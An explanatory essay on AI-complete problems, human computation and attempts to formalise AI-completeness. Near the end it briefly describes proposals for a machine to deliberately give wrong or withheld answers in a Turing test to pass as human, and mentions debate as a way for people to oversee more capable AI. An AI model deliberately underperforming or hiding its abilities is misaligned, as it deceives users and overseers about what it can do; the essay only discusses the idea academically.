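# AI-complete problems and human computation: tasks said to need human-level intelligence

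## Why some tasks are easy for people and hard for machines

Computers could multiply large numbers quickly from the 1940s onward, but for decades afterwards no program could reliably say what was in a photograph. People need schooling, paper and patience to multiply two thirty-digit numbers, but they can see at a glance that a picture shows a dog on a sofa. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) called the hardest problems of the second kind *AI-complete*, meaning that a machine able to solve one would have human-level intelligence in general. Others used the gap between people and machines to write tests that people pass and programs fail, and to build systems that hand parts of a computation to people, which they called *human computation*. Programs can now describe photographs too, so the question is why that took so much longer than multiplication.

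People automated multiplication first because they already had a written procedure for it. In the method taught at school, the pupil multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other, writes the results in the right columns, then adds the columns and carries. No step requires judgement, so a device that stores the times table up to nine, and can add and carry, will get the right answer.

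A photograph reaches a computer as numbers, each giving the brightness or colour of one point, but nobody had a procedure for getting from those numbers to the word "dog". The same dog produces different numbers when it turns sideways or lies in shade, while a cat on the same sofa in the same light may produce similar ones. People recognise the dog at once, but they couldn't supply the procedure because they can't explain how they do it.

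### Two meanings of "hard"

In computer science, "hard" has a technical meaning from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) explains it for outsiders. Difficulty depends on how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, *n*. The school method multiplies two *n*-digit numbers in about *n*² steps, so doubling the number of digits quadruples the work. A method that took 2ⁿ steps would double its work with each extra digit. For hundred-digit numbers, the first method takes about ten thousand steps and the second would take about 10³⁰.

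Theorists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the input size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, and inefficient if the time grows exponentially. Aaronson admits that this distinction is crude, because a method taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would in practice be faster than one taking *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. But such cases are rare, and the convention has worked well.

A problem is hard in this sense when *every possible* algorithm for it is slow, including those nobody has thought of. This makes hardness very difficult to prove, whereas one fast algorithm is enough to show that a problem is easy. Theorists therefore mostly compare problems with each other, using *reductions*. A reduction turns every instance of one problem into an instance of another, so that solving the second solves the first.

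In a small Sudoku, four squares by four, each digit from 1 to 4 must appear once in every row, column and two-by-two block. There are 64 statements of the form "this square holds this digit", each true or false. The rules can be written as conditions on those statements: every square holds at least one digit, no two squares in the same row, column or block hold the same digit, and the printed clues are true. A choice of true or false for each statement that meets all the conditions is a finished puzzle, and if no such choice exists, the puzzle has no solution. Finding such a choice for an arbitrary list of logical conditions is called the satisfiability problem, so any program that solves it can also solve Sudoku. The translation works for larger grids too, and the list of conditions grows only polynomially with the size of the grid.

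Sudoku belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, however long they take to find. A problem in NP is *NP-complete* if every problem in NP reduces to it. Satisfiability, Sudoku on grids of any size, and the travelling salesperson problem of finding a short route through many cities are all NP-complete. A fast (polynomial-time) method for one of them would give a fast method for all. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists, and whether one exists is the open question of P versus NP.

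Aaronson stresses that the problems complexity theorists call intractable seem at least as hard for people as for computers, so intractability does not identify the tasks that people find easy. Splitting a large number into its prime factors, for example, is slow for a computer and hopeless for an unaided person.

AI researchers who called vision or language hard meant only that they did not know how to write the program. They were not making a claim about how fast the required computation grows with the size of the problem. There was good reason to think that an efficient mechanism existed, since the human brain is a finite physical object and recognises a dog in a fraction of a second.

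The claim that the brain does something no computer can is harder to defend than it looks. Aaronson asks the reader to imagine a table listing every possible conversation up to some generous length, with a sensible next remark beside each. The table would not fit in the observable universe, but it is finite, so a computer could in principle produce every remark in it. The same goes for photographs of a fixed size and their descriptions. A sceptic would have to argue instead that any workable program would be impossibly large or slow, and nobody is close to proving that. Aaronson also describes an intermediate possibility, which he credits to the mathematician Gil Kalai, that an efficient program might exist but take exponential effort to find. For many years that would have been a fair description of computer vision, though programmers' failure to find a program was weak evidence that the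 search was hard in principle.

The two meanings overlap in at least one kind of case. A person sees immediately that 1,001 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only 1,000 holes. If the same fact is encoded as a satisfiability problem, the standard solvers of 2011 would try one arrangement of pigeons after another for an exponential number of steps. Mathematicians have proved that large classes of algorithms cannot avoid this. The person succeeds by recognizing this particular pattern, not by being good at satisfiability problems in general.

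### Skills too old to notice and rules nobody can state

Programmers found arithmetic and logic much easier to reproduce than sight. The best-known explanation came from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and the observation is now called Moravec's paradox. In *The Universal Robot*, written in the early 1990s, Moravec recalled how surprising the difference had been two decades earlier. By 1965 programs were proving theorems and solving calculus problems. Then groups at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs did worse than a six-month-old child. They took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed altogether.

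Moravec argued that evolution explains the difference. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain became efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and we are not very good at it. We didn't notice this until we had computers to compare ourselves with. William Shanks spent several years computing pi by hand and published 707 digits in 1873, but every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion digits in a few months. Moravec estimated that an average computer of the day was a million times more capable than a person at arithmetic, roughly equal in narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense.

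The evolutionary story is plausible, but it mainly explains why seeing *feels* easy. Moravec argued separately that seeing is a large computation. The retina's four layers of nerve cells detect edges and motion, and so did some existing vision programs. To match the retina's output at the retina's speed, those programs would need about a billion calculations per second, which in the early 1990s meant a leading supercomputer. Scaling up to the whole brain gave ten trillion. The second figure deserves little trust because it is extrapolated from one well-studied piece of tissue. But even the first removes much of the paradox, because it means that glancing at the dog takes an enormous amount of work that people don't notice doing.

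Faster machines would still have needed a program, and people cannot always explain how they do the task to be programmed. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," wrote the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi (Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*). A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and may ride perfectly well with a mistaken theory of it. We recognise a friend instantly, yet any description we can give of the face would fit millions of other people. British police of the time had witnesses assemble a likeness from a file of 550 facial features, and even then the result served as only one clue among others.

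Polanyi also cited experiments. In one, the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects soon came to expect a shock after those syllables, but they named the wrong ones when the experimenters asked which they were. A programmer who asks people how they tell a dog from a cat may likewise get sincere answers that are useless as instructions. Economists later called this gap between what people can do and what they can explain Polanyi's paradox.

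There may still be rules to find. Polanyi granted that studies of movement can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, but argued that people had the skill before anyone identified those acts, and that practising them separately does not produce the whole skill. Polanyi also described how people teach such knowledge. The teacher points at instances, and the pupil works out through their own effort what the teacher was unable to say.

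Learning from examples similarly lets machines do without the missing rules. People label many photographs with the right word. A program with many adjustable values computes a word from the pixels of each picture, and a training procedure compares this word with the human label and shifts the values slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the values amount to a procedure for recognising dogs, though nobody wrote it and it is not easy to read. The human work moves from writing rules to looking at pictures and labelling them, as with ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which many vision programs trained.

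### When computers were people

In their 2011 textbook *Human Computation*, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientists Edith Law and Luis von Ahn remarked that the people who label such data are in effect "acting as human computers". They define computation as the mapping of an input to an output by an explicit, finite set of instructions, and human computation as computation that people carry out. A human computation system organises people to do this. They may perform the basic operations, decide which operation comes next, or even put together the procedure itself.

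Which steps count as basic depends on the system. A basic step may be adding two numbers or typing a word that describes a picture. The instruction to describe a picture is explicit, but how the person does it is what Polanyi said we cannot tell. The arrangement is useful because the designer has to specify only how the steps fit together, not how people see.

Human computation does not include projects such as SETI@home, a search for radio signals from other civilisations, because volunteers only lend their idle processors and the machines do all the work. Alexander Quinn and Benjamin Bederson's 2011 survey, *Human Computation*, also excludes Wikipedia, because its contributors choose what to write about and no system directs them. The survey traces the modern use of the term to von Ahn's 2005 doctoral thesis, which limited it to problems that computers cannot yet solve. Under this narrower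 definition, which is the usual one in practice, a task stops counting as human computation once computers can do it. The broader definition also includes tasks that computers can already do, such as a clerk's work adding up a column of numbers.

Before tabulating machines spread, a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living. In 1758 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut tried to predict the return of Halley's comet, whose orbit takes 74 to 79 years because the planets speed it up or slow it down. His model had no neat solution and required extensive arithmetic. Clairaut and two friends, the astronomers Joseph Lalande and Nicole-Reine Lepaute, worked at a table in the Luxembourg Palace for nearly five months, according to PSW Science's *The 2,132nd Meeting of the Society*. They predicted that the comet would pass closest to the sun on 13 April 1759, which was off by about a month.

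The Mathematical Tables Project, which began in New York in 1938 as work relief for the unemployed, employed some 450 people at its height, most of whom knew little mathematics. Gertrude Blanch, who had a doctorate in mathematics and had been keeping books for a hat store, turned methods from the scientific literature into worksheets they could follow. NIST's *Prehistory*, a history by the US standards institute, describes a staff in which most people only added, fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and one or two divided. The workers did not understand negative numbers, so they used black and red pencils. A sign on the wall stated that black plus black makes black, that red plus red makes red, and that anyone with one of each should hand the sheet to Group 2.

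Doing every sum twice was not enough to catch errors, because people who follow the same method tend to make the same mistakes. MAA's *Mathematics for the Unemployed* recounts how Blanch addressed this by having the workers subtract neighbouring entries in a table, then subtract neighbouring results, and so on. For the squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, the first differences are 3, 5, 7, 9 and the second are 2, 2, 2. If 17 is written in place of 16, the second differences become 2, 3, 0, which shows where to look for the error.

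Worksheets like these were very nearly programs. Once electronic machines could follow such instructions, the people had no advantage left, and by the 1960s machines did nearly all the calculating, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in an article on the human computers. But Blanch's own job, which was to find a method, break it into steps and devise a check, stayed with people for much longer. The historian Lorraine Daston (2018) similarly argues in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* that making calculation algorithmic was still a long way from making intelligence algorithmic.

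In the 2000s, researchers brought people back into computation for steps that nobody had managed to write out as worksheet instructions, such as naming the objects in a picture or judging the mood of a piece of music. The Mathematical Tables Project had housed its staff in a building near Times Square, whereas Law and von Ahn expected the web to supply millions of human computers.

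## What it means to call a problem AI-complete

Fanya Montalvo, a computer scientist who worked on vision and diagrams at MIT in the 1980s, coined the term *AI-complete* by analogy with NP-complete. The evidence for this is a footnote in *Thinking About Foreign Policy* (1988), where John Mallery credited her with the term and explained that an AI-complete problem is as difficult as the central problem of AI, making computers as intelligent as people. Mallery, a political scientist who also belonged to MIT's AI laboratory, wanted computers to analyse political texts. He used the term to warn readers that computers might be a long way from fully understanding ordinary language.

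Erik Mueller had already used the term "AI-complete" in a 1987 dissertation on daydreaming at the University of California, Los Angeles. He called daydreaming "but one more AI-complete problem" and added that solving any one problem in AI would solve all the others. He probably expected readers to know of several such problems, since he wrote "one more".

In 1991 Eric Raymond added "AI-complete" to the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang. The entry defined an AI-complete problem as one whose solution "presupposes" human-level intelligence, and gave vision and natural language as examples. A year later Stuart Shapiro, the editor of the *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence*, listed four AI-complete areas: natural language understanding, problem solving, knowledge representation and reasoning, and vision. Computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*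 (2012) quotes both the entry and Shapiro's reasons for each area.

These early uses lacked the reductions that give NP-completeness its meaning. Nobody had shown how to turn every problem in AI into a problem about vision, for example, or even what that would involve. Until mathematical definitions appeared, the case for calling a problem AI-complete rested on informal arguments, the best known of which was already about thirty years old.

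### The box in the pen

In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), the philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel asked how a machine could translate a four-sentence story. Little John is looking for his toy box, and he finds it. The third sentence is "The box was in the pen," and in the fourth John is very happy. Bar-Hillel assumed for simplicity that "pen" could mean only a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. If the target language has a different word for each, the translator must choose. Anyone who knows English chooses the playpen without noticing, but Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to make that choice.

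He explained that readers know how big things are. A toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen, and neither the story nor the dictionary contains this fact.

Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum started much of the research on machine translation, proposed determining a word's meaning from enough of the words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers, because authors write for them, and that Weaver had no grounds for extending it to machines. Nearby words can also mislead. A program that takes "pen" to mean a writing pen whenever "inkstand" appears in the same sentence will translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly and "The inkstand was in the pen" incorrectly, though the two sentences contain the same words.

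When Bar-Hillel put this to colleagues, they first suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. A programmer can easily fix a single sentence by adding a rule that boxes do not fit inside writing pens, but the next ambiguous sentence will need a different fact, perhaps one unrelated to size. To translate "He took his fishing rod to the bank", a machine needs to know where people fish. Nobody can list in advance all the facts that future sentences will require, so the machine would need what Bar-Hillel called "a universal encyclopedia", an idea he thought "utterly chimerical".

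He supported this by arguing that people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. This example weakens his argument as much as it supports it, because people infer such facts when they need them instead of storing them, and a machine with the number eight and a rule for comparing numbers could do the same. Bar-Hillel granted this, but objected that nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine draw such inferences in the circumstances in which a person would. The difficulty was real, since a program that can infer endless facts about chairs still has to find the one that matters. But his objection described the state of research in 1960, so it doesn't justify the word "imaginable".

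Bar-Hillel did not know how often sentences like his example occur, and he was ready to believe that some scientific articles contain none. But he was asking whether machines could translate as well as a qualified human, and by that standard even occasional failures make a human editor necessary.

He also warned that partial success looks more impressive than it is. By his rough count, the words of a twenty-word Russian sentence may allow tens of thousands of combinations of English meanings. If a program settles all but four of the words, and each of those four has three possible meanings, only 3⁴ = 81 combinations remain, so the work seems nearly finished. But Bar-Hillel expected the last fifth to take many times the effort of the rest, and a few percent to be out of reach altogether. Later descriptions of problems as AI-complete also required more than partial success. The Jargon File's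 example is a system that sees "as well as a human".

### Two claims under one name

People who call a problem AI-complete usually mean that solving it requires general intelligence and that a system able to solve it could do everything else people can do. Bar-Hillel argued that translating as well as a person requires wide knowledge of the world, but he did not argue that a machine able to translate could also do everything else.

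The early sources make different claims. The Jargon File's word "presupposes" refers only to what the task requires, while Mueller's remark about daydreaming is about what a solution would give. Shapiro made both claims about vision, saying that interpreting images may require general intelligence and that interpreting them correctly implies having it.

Shapiro argued that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, so a complete language system would be a complete intelligent system. That conclusion needs more support, because a machine might have all the knowledge in an encyclopedia and still be unable to plan a journey or find its way across a room. His case for problem solving has a different weakness. Every area of AI consists of problems to solve, so problem solving includes all of AI, but only because he defines it that broadly.

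A task might require general intelligence without letting anyone use that intelligence for other tasks. Suppose, for example, that nobody, human or machine, could play championship chess without general intelligence. A machine that took in positions and returned winning moves would then have general intelligence, but its owner could not use it to translate a letter, because the letter cannot be written as a chess position. Yampolskiy excludes chess from the AI-complete problems because a starting position on an ordinary board can hold only a limited amount of information.

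A machine that could converse on any subject as well as a person could also translate a letter, advise on a contract and explain a joke, since people can put all of those requests into words. But it might not need intelligence to do so. Aaronson imagines a table of every possible conversation, which would reply by looking up stored remarks, and many people would hesitate to call a table intelligent. The table is far too large to build, so the example shows only that the claim that conversation is enough for these other tasks is logically separate from the claim that it requires intelligence.

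More realistically, someone might find a method for conversation without first working out what intelligence is, and then discover that the method handles everything else as well. Similarly, because satisfiability is NP-complete, anyone who invented a fast method for it would also have a fast method for Sudoku, even without having thought about Sudoku.

These examples will not persuade anyone who defines general intelligence as the ability to do all the tasks, by whatever means. By that definition, the table is intelligent, the chess machine is not, and the two claims are equivalent. The claims differ for people who use "intelligence" to mean whatever in a person makes the tasks possible.

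The two claims also lead to opposite advice. Working on translation directly is a waste of time if it requires general intelligence, but there is hardly a better problem to work on if solving it would solve every other AI problem too.

### Brittle programs and Cyc

In the 1980s, *expert systems* gave AI researchers a new reason to believe that even narrow tasks require broad knowledge. These programs, the commercial success of the period, applied a large set of rules to a specialist's task, such as diagnosing a disease. Engineers wrote the rules from interviews with specialists. According to Mallery, the systems contained between 300 and 15,000 rules, and a moderately complex one took about two years to build. The specialists could not state everything they knew, a difficulty Polanyi had already described.

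Expert systems worked in narrow, clearly bounded areas where little changed. They failed suddenly on cases their programmers had not expected, a problem engineers called *brittleness*. For example, a nurse might swap the labels on two blood samples before a program uses the test results to diagnose infections. If the results indicated that a 70-year-old man was pregnant, a doctor would suspect a labeling error. The program has no rules about mislabeled samples, so it would apply its rules about blood and produce a diagnosis.

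Mallery observed that doctors always checked the diagnoses of medical expert systems before acting on them. He thought that share-trading programs had the same weakness, but nobody checked their decisions. The programs bought and sold according to how fast prices were moving, which made the movements larger, and they lacked the common sense to recognize an unreasonable price. Like Moravec, he concluded that the knowledge of specialists had proved easier to program than the knowledge everybody has.

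In 1984 Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, began a project called Cyc to supply the common knowledge directly. People would write down, in a formal language that a computer could reason with, the everyday facts that encyclopedias leave out because readers already know them. One might be that a person cannot be in two places at once. Cyc also included programs for drawing inferences from the facts, which the problem of the eight chairs required, so Lenat was trying to build much the same thing that Bar-Hillel had called chimerical.

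The plan made sense only if brittle programs in medicine, finance and language all lacked the same very large store of common knowledge. In that case, making any one of them reliable would require building the store, and building it would do much to fix the others. This reasoning made both halves of the AI-complete claim look reasonable.

It was still a hypothesis about why the programs failed, and Mallery offered another. An expert system had rules but no record of the cases behind them, so when a rule was wrong, the system had nothing to learn a better one from. Mallery wanted programs that would form their own concepts from examples and solve new problems by analogy with old ones. If he was right, no number of people typing in facts would have been enough. Neither he nor Lenat expected more rules about a narrow program's specialty to be enough to make it reliable.

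### What the label told colleagues and funders

People also used the term to tell each other which problems not to attempt. The Jargon File's *AI-complete* entry summarizes its definition as "just too hard". According to a reference page on the online forum LessWrong, people usually use the term to convey how difficult a problem is, although researchers have tried to define the term mathematically.

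Mallery's use of the term fits this social reading. Soon after calling language understanding AI-complete, he described RELATUS, a program that he and a colleague had built to analyse political texts. It accepted only English that was "literal and explicit", and the team had used it on more than a hundred pages written by people playing several rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Calling the full problem as hard as building a human mind gave readers a reason to see a program limited to restricted English as sensible work rather than a disappointment.

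Bar-Hillel had made a similar case to funders before the term existed. In *Report on the State of Machine Translation*, written for the US Office of Naval Research, Bar Hillel (1959) called fully automatic, high-quality translation an unreasonable aim. In the 1960 paper he accused researchers of misleading themselves and the agencies that paid them. They had turned down useful systems that split the work between a machine and a person because they believed that complete automation was close. Bar Hillel (1962) predicted that fully automatic translation would never approach the quality of qualified translators, even for scientific texts.

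Oettinger (1963), who worked on translation himself, agreed with the main outlines of the critique and thought it too well known to repeat. He blamed the inflated hopes on "over-zealous propagandists" on both sides of the Iron Curtain and on the wishful thinking of potential users.

Bar-Hillel's practical advice was sound whether or not his prediction was, because in 1960 a partly automatic system could have saved translators' time and nobody knew how to build a fully automatic one. But "don't wait for this" is a much weaker statement than "this requires human-level intelligence", and the term AI-complete made it easy to assert the stronger one when the evidence supported only the weaker. People also applied the term to some surprising problems. Yampolskiy's list of candidates includes dreaming, choosing between the senses of a word, and keeping biomedical vocabularies up to date. The "pen"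 example makes a case for choosing between senses, but it is harder to believe that automating the upkeep of a medical vocabulary would require human-level intelligence.

### What failed attempts can prove

Apart from arguments like Bar-Hillel's, the main evidence was that everyone had failed. According to the 1991 entry, all attempts so far to solve vision and language had failed because of the amount of context and "intelligence" they seemed to require. Later editions of the Jargon File repeated the sentence and changed only the year in brackets, to 1993, then 1996, then 2003.

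Twelve more years of failure make it less likely that there was a narrow method that was easy to find. But people failed with the methods they tried, on the computers they had, which cannot prove that no narrow method exists.

The belief that NP-complete problems have no fast solution also rests partly on failed attempts to find one, but because these problems can be reduced to one another, a failure on one is evidence about the others. Each failed search for a fast way to solve Sudoku or satisfiability is evidence about both. Failures in vision are little evidence about language unless someone can show how to turn a problem in one into a problem in the other.

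The fact that a person uses thought or knowledge of the world to do a task doesn't show that a machine would need general intelligence to do it. People use general intelligence to play chess, but programs that can only play chess now beat every human player.

Bar-Hillel's argument depends on the same inference. He was right that a reader chooses the playpen by knowing the sizes of things. But a program needs only to make the same choice, and it might do so another way, such as by comparing millions of other texts in which toys, boxes and children appear near playpens. His reply to Weaver doesn't rule this out, because it concerned a machine that uses only the surrounding paragraph or, at most, the surrounding book. Programs trained on very large collections of text later learned to translate well without anyone first writing the universal encyclopedia, though whether such programs are narrow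 is a separate question.

Like any proof of hardness, a proof that no narrow method can solve a task would have to cover every possible program. It would therefore need an exact definition of the task and an exact criterion for calling a program narrow. Neither existed for vision or language when Raymond and Shapiro published their definitions.

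## Attempts to define AI-completeness mathematically

Computer scientists began to publish exact definitions in the 2000s. Luis von Ahn and colleagues published an early one in 2003, but it still relied partly on opinion, because a problem counted as hard only if AI researchers agreed that it was. Eyal Amir, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, wanted a theory relating the main problems of AI to each other. Researchers had been solving pieces of these problems in isolation, and Amir thought this missed the underlying computational difficulty, according to *Eyal Amir*, a University of Illinois profile of his research.

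In *Towards a theory of AI completeness* (2007), Shahaf and Amir added a person to the standard mathematical model of a computer. They hoped to measure progress in AI on one scale instead of using a different measure for every problem.

### A Turing machine that can ask a person

The standard model of computation is the *Turing machine*, a device that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape by following a fixed list of rules. Theorists often give it an *oracle*, an imaginary subroutine that answers every question of a certain kind in one step. Even if an oracle can't be built, theorists can use it to study what else a machine could do with those answers.

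In Shahaf and Amir's *human-assisted Turing machine*, the oracle is a person. The program runs normally until it reaches a step it cannot carry out, then sends the person a question and continues with the answer.

Each kind of question is a set of strings for which the right answer is yes. One such set is all the photographs that contain a dog, written out as numbers. In the simplest version of the model, the human oracle is a list of these sets, and the person answers any question about them in constant time. Yampolskiy describes three more realistic versions. The first gives each set a function for how long the person takes, so that a long letter can take longer to judge than a short one. The second gives each set a probability that the person answers correctly. The third includes a reward, because people do better on some tasks when they are paid.

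Shahaf and Amir counted the person's effort and the machine's effort separately, so an algorithm's complexity is a pair of numbers. Šekrst's *AI-Completeness* (2020) illustrates this with the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with either a person or a program, and the program passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which it is. A human-assisted machine can pass easily by forwarding every message to the person assisting it.

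For a conversation of *n* sentences, the cost is ⟨O(*n*), O(*n*)⟩, where the first term is the human's cost and the second is the machine's. O(*n*) means that the effort grows at most in proportion to *n*. This assumes that the person remembers the conversation. If the person forgets, the program has to resend the whole conversation with each new sentence, for a total of 1 + 2 + … + *n* sentences. For a conversation of 100 sentences, that total is 5,050. The machine's cost then rises to O(*n*²), and so does the human's if reading time is proportional to message length.

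Šekrst gives reading printed or handwritten text a likely complexity of ⟨O(1), poly(*n*)⟩, meaning a fixed amount of human effort and a polynomial amount of machine effort. For example, a person might label a fixed number of sample letters, after which the program could read documents of any length.

These pairs describe algorithms, and it is harder to use them to measure the difficulty of a problem. One algorithm may use a lot of human effort and little computing, while another does the reverse, and neither is simply better. Showing that a problem needs a certain amount of human effort would require a proof that no algorithm solves it with less. The model also takes the list of things people can do as given, so it cannot explain what those things have in common.

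Crouser, Hescott and Chang (2014) still found the separate accounts useful. In *Toward complexity measures for systems involving human computation*, they proposed a similar Human Oracle Model and used it to compare several existing systems that send work to people.

AI safety researchers now measure human effort because they want people to check the work of programs that may be more capable than the people checking them. One proposed method is *debate*, in which two AI models argue for different answers and a human judge decides between them. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that a judge can verify any polynomial-time computation with a constant amount of human judgement, even if the computation itself uses human judgement. The proof assumes that the debating models can predict people's judgements very accurately. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts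 the bits of the debate that the judge has to inspect. For a yes-or-no question that depends on all *n* bits of its input, this number must grow at least as fast as log *n*, which increases by only a constant when *n* doubles.

In Shahaf and Amir's model, a person supplies answers that the machine lacks, but work on debate often assumes that the machine is the more capable of the two. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), early debate papers assumed that the person could solve only problems with polynomial-time methods and that the AI could solve much harder ones. The paper objects that this leaves out how the AI would learn to solve the harder problems.

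### Two human oracles and three definitions

Human oracles measure the help that a program gets from people, but they do not by themselves make any problem "complete". Demasi, Szwarcfiter and Cruz (2010), in *A Theoretical Framework to Formalize AGI-Hard Problems*, took a step in that direction. They separated the problems that require human-level intelligence from those that do not, and called a problem *AGI-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem that requires it. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.)

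Yampolskiy's 2012 definitions follow NP-completeness more closely. They begin with a function that takes a string of symbols and returns another, as a person at a terminal would. One version, *HumanBest*, combines all human minds and can do anything any person can do. The other, *HumanAverage*, returns the average decision of all human minds as their number goes to infinity.

Ordinary programs may convert the format, for instance by displaying a string of zeros and ones as a video. Yampolskiy allows no other help. With more help, a person could do whatever the computer can, and the function would no longer describe human ability.

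An *AI problem* is any problem that the human oracle can solve. The other definitions are:

- A problem is *AI-complete* if it is an AI problem and a polynomial-time procedure can convert every AI problem into it.
- A problem is *AI-hard* if some AI-complete problem reduces to it in polynomial time. People may or may not be able to solve it.
- A problem is *AI-easy* if a polynomial-time program could solve it with the help of an oracle for some AI problem.

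The name "AI-easy" is confusing because it covers everything that is no harder than an AI problem. This includes multiplication, but also explaining a poem, if people can do that.

Both oracles are hard to define precisely. HumanBest has access to every correct answer that anyone can give, but people also give many wrong answers, so it needs a way to pick out the correct ones. HumanAverage could not answer a question written in English, because most people cannot read English. It is also unclear how to average two sentences. Yampolskiy suggests that, for some problems, an aggregate of many people's answers could replace the simple average, following the approach in James Surowiecki's 2004 book *The Wisdom of Crowds*.

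### From the Turing test to speech and programming

Yampolskiy's first AI-complete problem is the Turing test. He has to show that it is an AI problem and that every other AI problem converts into it. He thinks the first follows from the definitions, because the test requires human-like performance and the oracle provides it.

The second part concerns any problem the oracle can solve, such as translating a letter. The letter is the input string and the translation is the output string. A judge in a Turing test can give the letter to the contestant as a question and expect the translation as the reply. Copying the letter into a question takes very little time, so the conversion takes polynomial time.

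Once one problem is known to be complete, a theorist can prove others complete by reducing the first to them. Richard Karp did this for 21 NP-complete problems in 1972, and Yampolskiy hoped to start a similar list for AI.

Yampolskiy next considers question answering. A program with an oracle that answered questions as well as a person could turn each of the judge's remarks into a question and return the oracle's answer. He adds that the questions must be able to include earlier parts of the conversation. He thought programs could already handle isolated questions, because IBM's Watson had done well against human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

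An oracle that understands speech could also answer written questions, because text-to-speech software can read any written question aloud to it. This works only if understanding a question includes answering it. An oracle that merely transcribed speech would only return the text of the question.

Yampolskiy defines programming as turning a description in ordinary language into a program that meets all its requirements, including unstated ones. For example, a student asked to write a noughts-and-crosses program knows that it should not take an hour over each move. A machine with access to a programming oracle could pass a Turing test by requesting, for each of the judge's remarks, a program that responds as an average person would. The program might be a single line that prints a fixed reply, but the oracle would have to work out the reply to write it. Programming is therefore at least as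 hard as the Turing test.

Yampolskiy calls programming AI-hard but not AI-complete, because people cannot solve every instance of it. His example is the assignment "Write a program to pass Turing Test", which nobody knew how to do in 2012. People might learn how, so a safer example would be writing a program that can tell whether any given program will eventually stop, which Turing proved impossible.

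Chess is left off the list because a position holds too little information. Each of the 64 squares is either empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so there are at most 13⁶⁴ arrangements, enough to encode about thirty characters of text. That is room for "The box was in the pen" but not for the rest of Bar-Hillel's story.

This reason applies only to the ordinary board. On a board of *n* by *n* squares, a position can hold any amount of information if *n* is large enough. Aaronson notes that chess on such boards is complete for exponential time, which means that any yes-or-no problem a program can solve in exponential time reduces to it. If exponential time were enough for programs to do everything people do, giant chess would be AI-hard, but not AI-complete, because people cannot play it perfectly. But few people who call a problem AI-hard are thinking of problems like giant chess.

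### Passing the test without giving the answer

Yampolskiy's proof treats the contestant's reply as the solution to the problem, but a contestant in a Turing test only has to seem human. If the judge asks for the proof of a difficult theorem, a program can say "I don't know", as most people would, and still pass. HumanBest would supply the proof if some mathematician could. The reduction therefore fails, because a program can pass the Turing test without solving the problem.

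Sometimes the program even has to hide an answer it has. Turing expected that a machine taking his test "would not attempt to give the right answers to the arithmetic problems", since its speed and accuracy would reveal that it was a machine. Trazzi and Yampolskiy argue in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) that designers must deliberately limit a machine's abilities for it to pass. They also repeat the claim that the Turing test is AI-complete because any AI problem can be put to the contestant as a question. These two positions are hard to reconcile, because if a machine has to withhold correct answers to pass, nobody can rely on a passing machine to provide them.

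HumanAverage avoids the conflict, because the average person cannot prove the theorem either. But the class of AI problems then excludes everything that only a minority of people can do. Translating a letter from Russian into English would no longer be an AI problem, although translation was one of the tasks the term AI-complete was meant to describe.

The judge could instead require the contestant to match the best human expert on every subject. A program that passed this harder test would solve every AI problem that fits into a conversation, but only because the test includes all those problems. The proof would resemble Shapiro's argument that problem solving is AI-complete because all of AI consists of problems to solve.

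### When the conversion does all the work

A correct reduction can still be uninformative. If every AI problem can be solved by an efficient program, even one nobody has found yet, then testing whether a number is even is AI-complete.

The conversion from dog recognition to this problem runs the efficient dog-recognition program on the photograph and outputs 2 if the program finds a dog and 3 otherwise. The number is even exactly when the photograph shows a dog, and the conversion takes only polynomial time. The same method works with any yes-or-no AI problem in place of evenness, as long as its answer is sometimes yes and sometimes no.

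Aaronson describes this difficulty for P, the class of problems that programs can solve in polynomial time. Applying the definition of NP-completeness to P would make every problem in P complete, because a polynomial-time program could ignore the oracle and solve any problem in P itself. NP-completeness avoids this if, as most theorists believe, some problems in NP have no polynomial-time solution. The corresponding assumption for AI would be that no efficient program can do everything people can do. So Yampolskiy's definition distinguishes hard problems from easy ones only if efficient human-level AI is impossible, which most people who use the term "AI-complete" do not believe.

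The definition requires only that a conversion procedure exist, even if nobody knows it. A defender could reply that nobody can perform the conversion without first having the program that recognises dogs. That is true in practice, and it is probably why the result sounds so absurd, but it does not change the result.

Aaronson uses a waterfall to show why the conversion matters. Some philosophers have argued that a waterfall could count as carrying out any computation, including playing chess, if its states were labelled suitably. To get a chess move from it, someone would have to translate the position into a state of the water and the resulting state back into a move. Aaronson conjectures that any program able to do this translation could play just as well without the waterfall.

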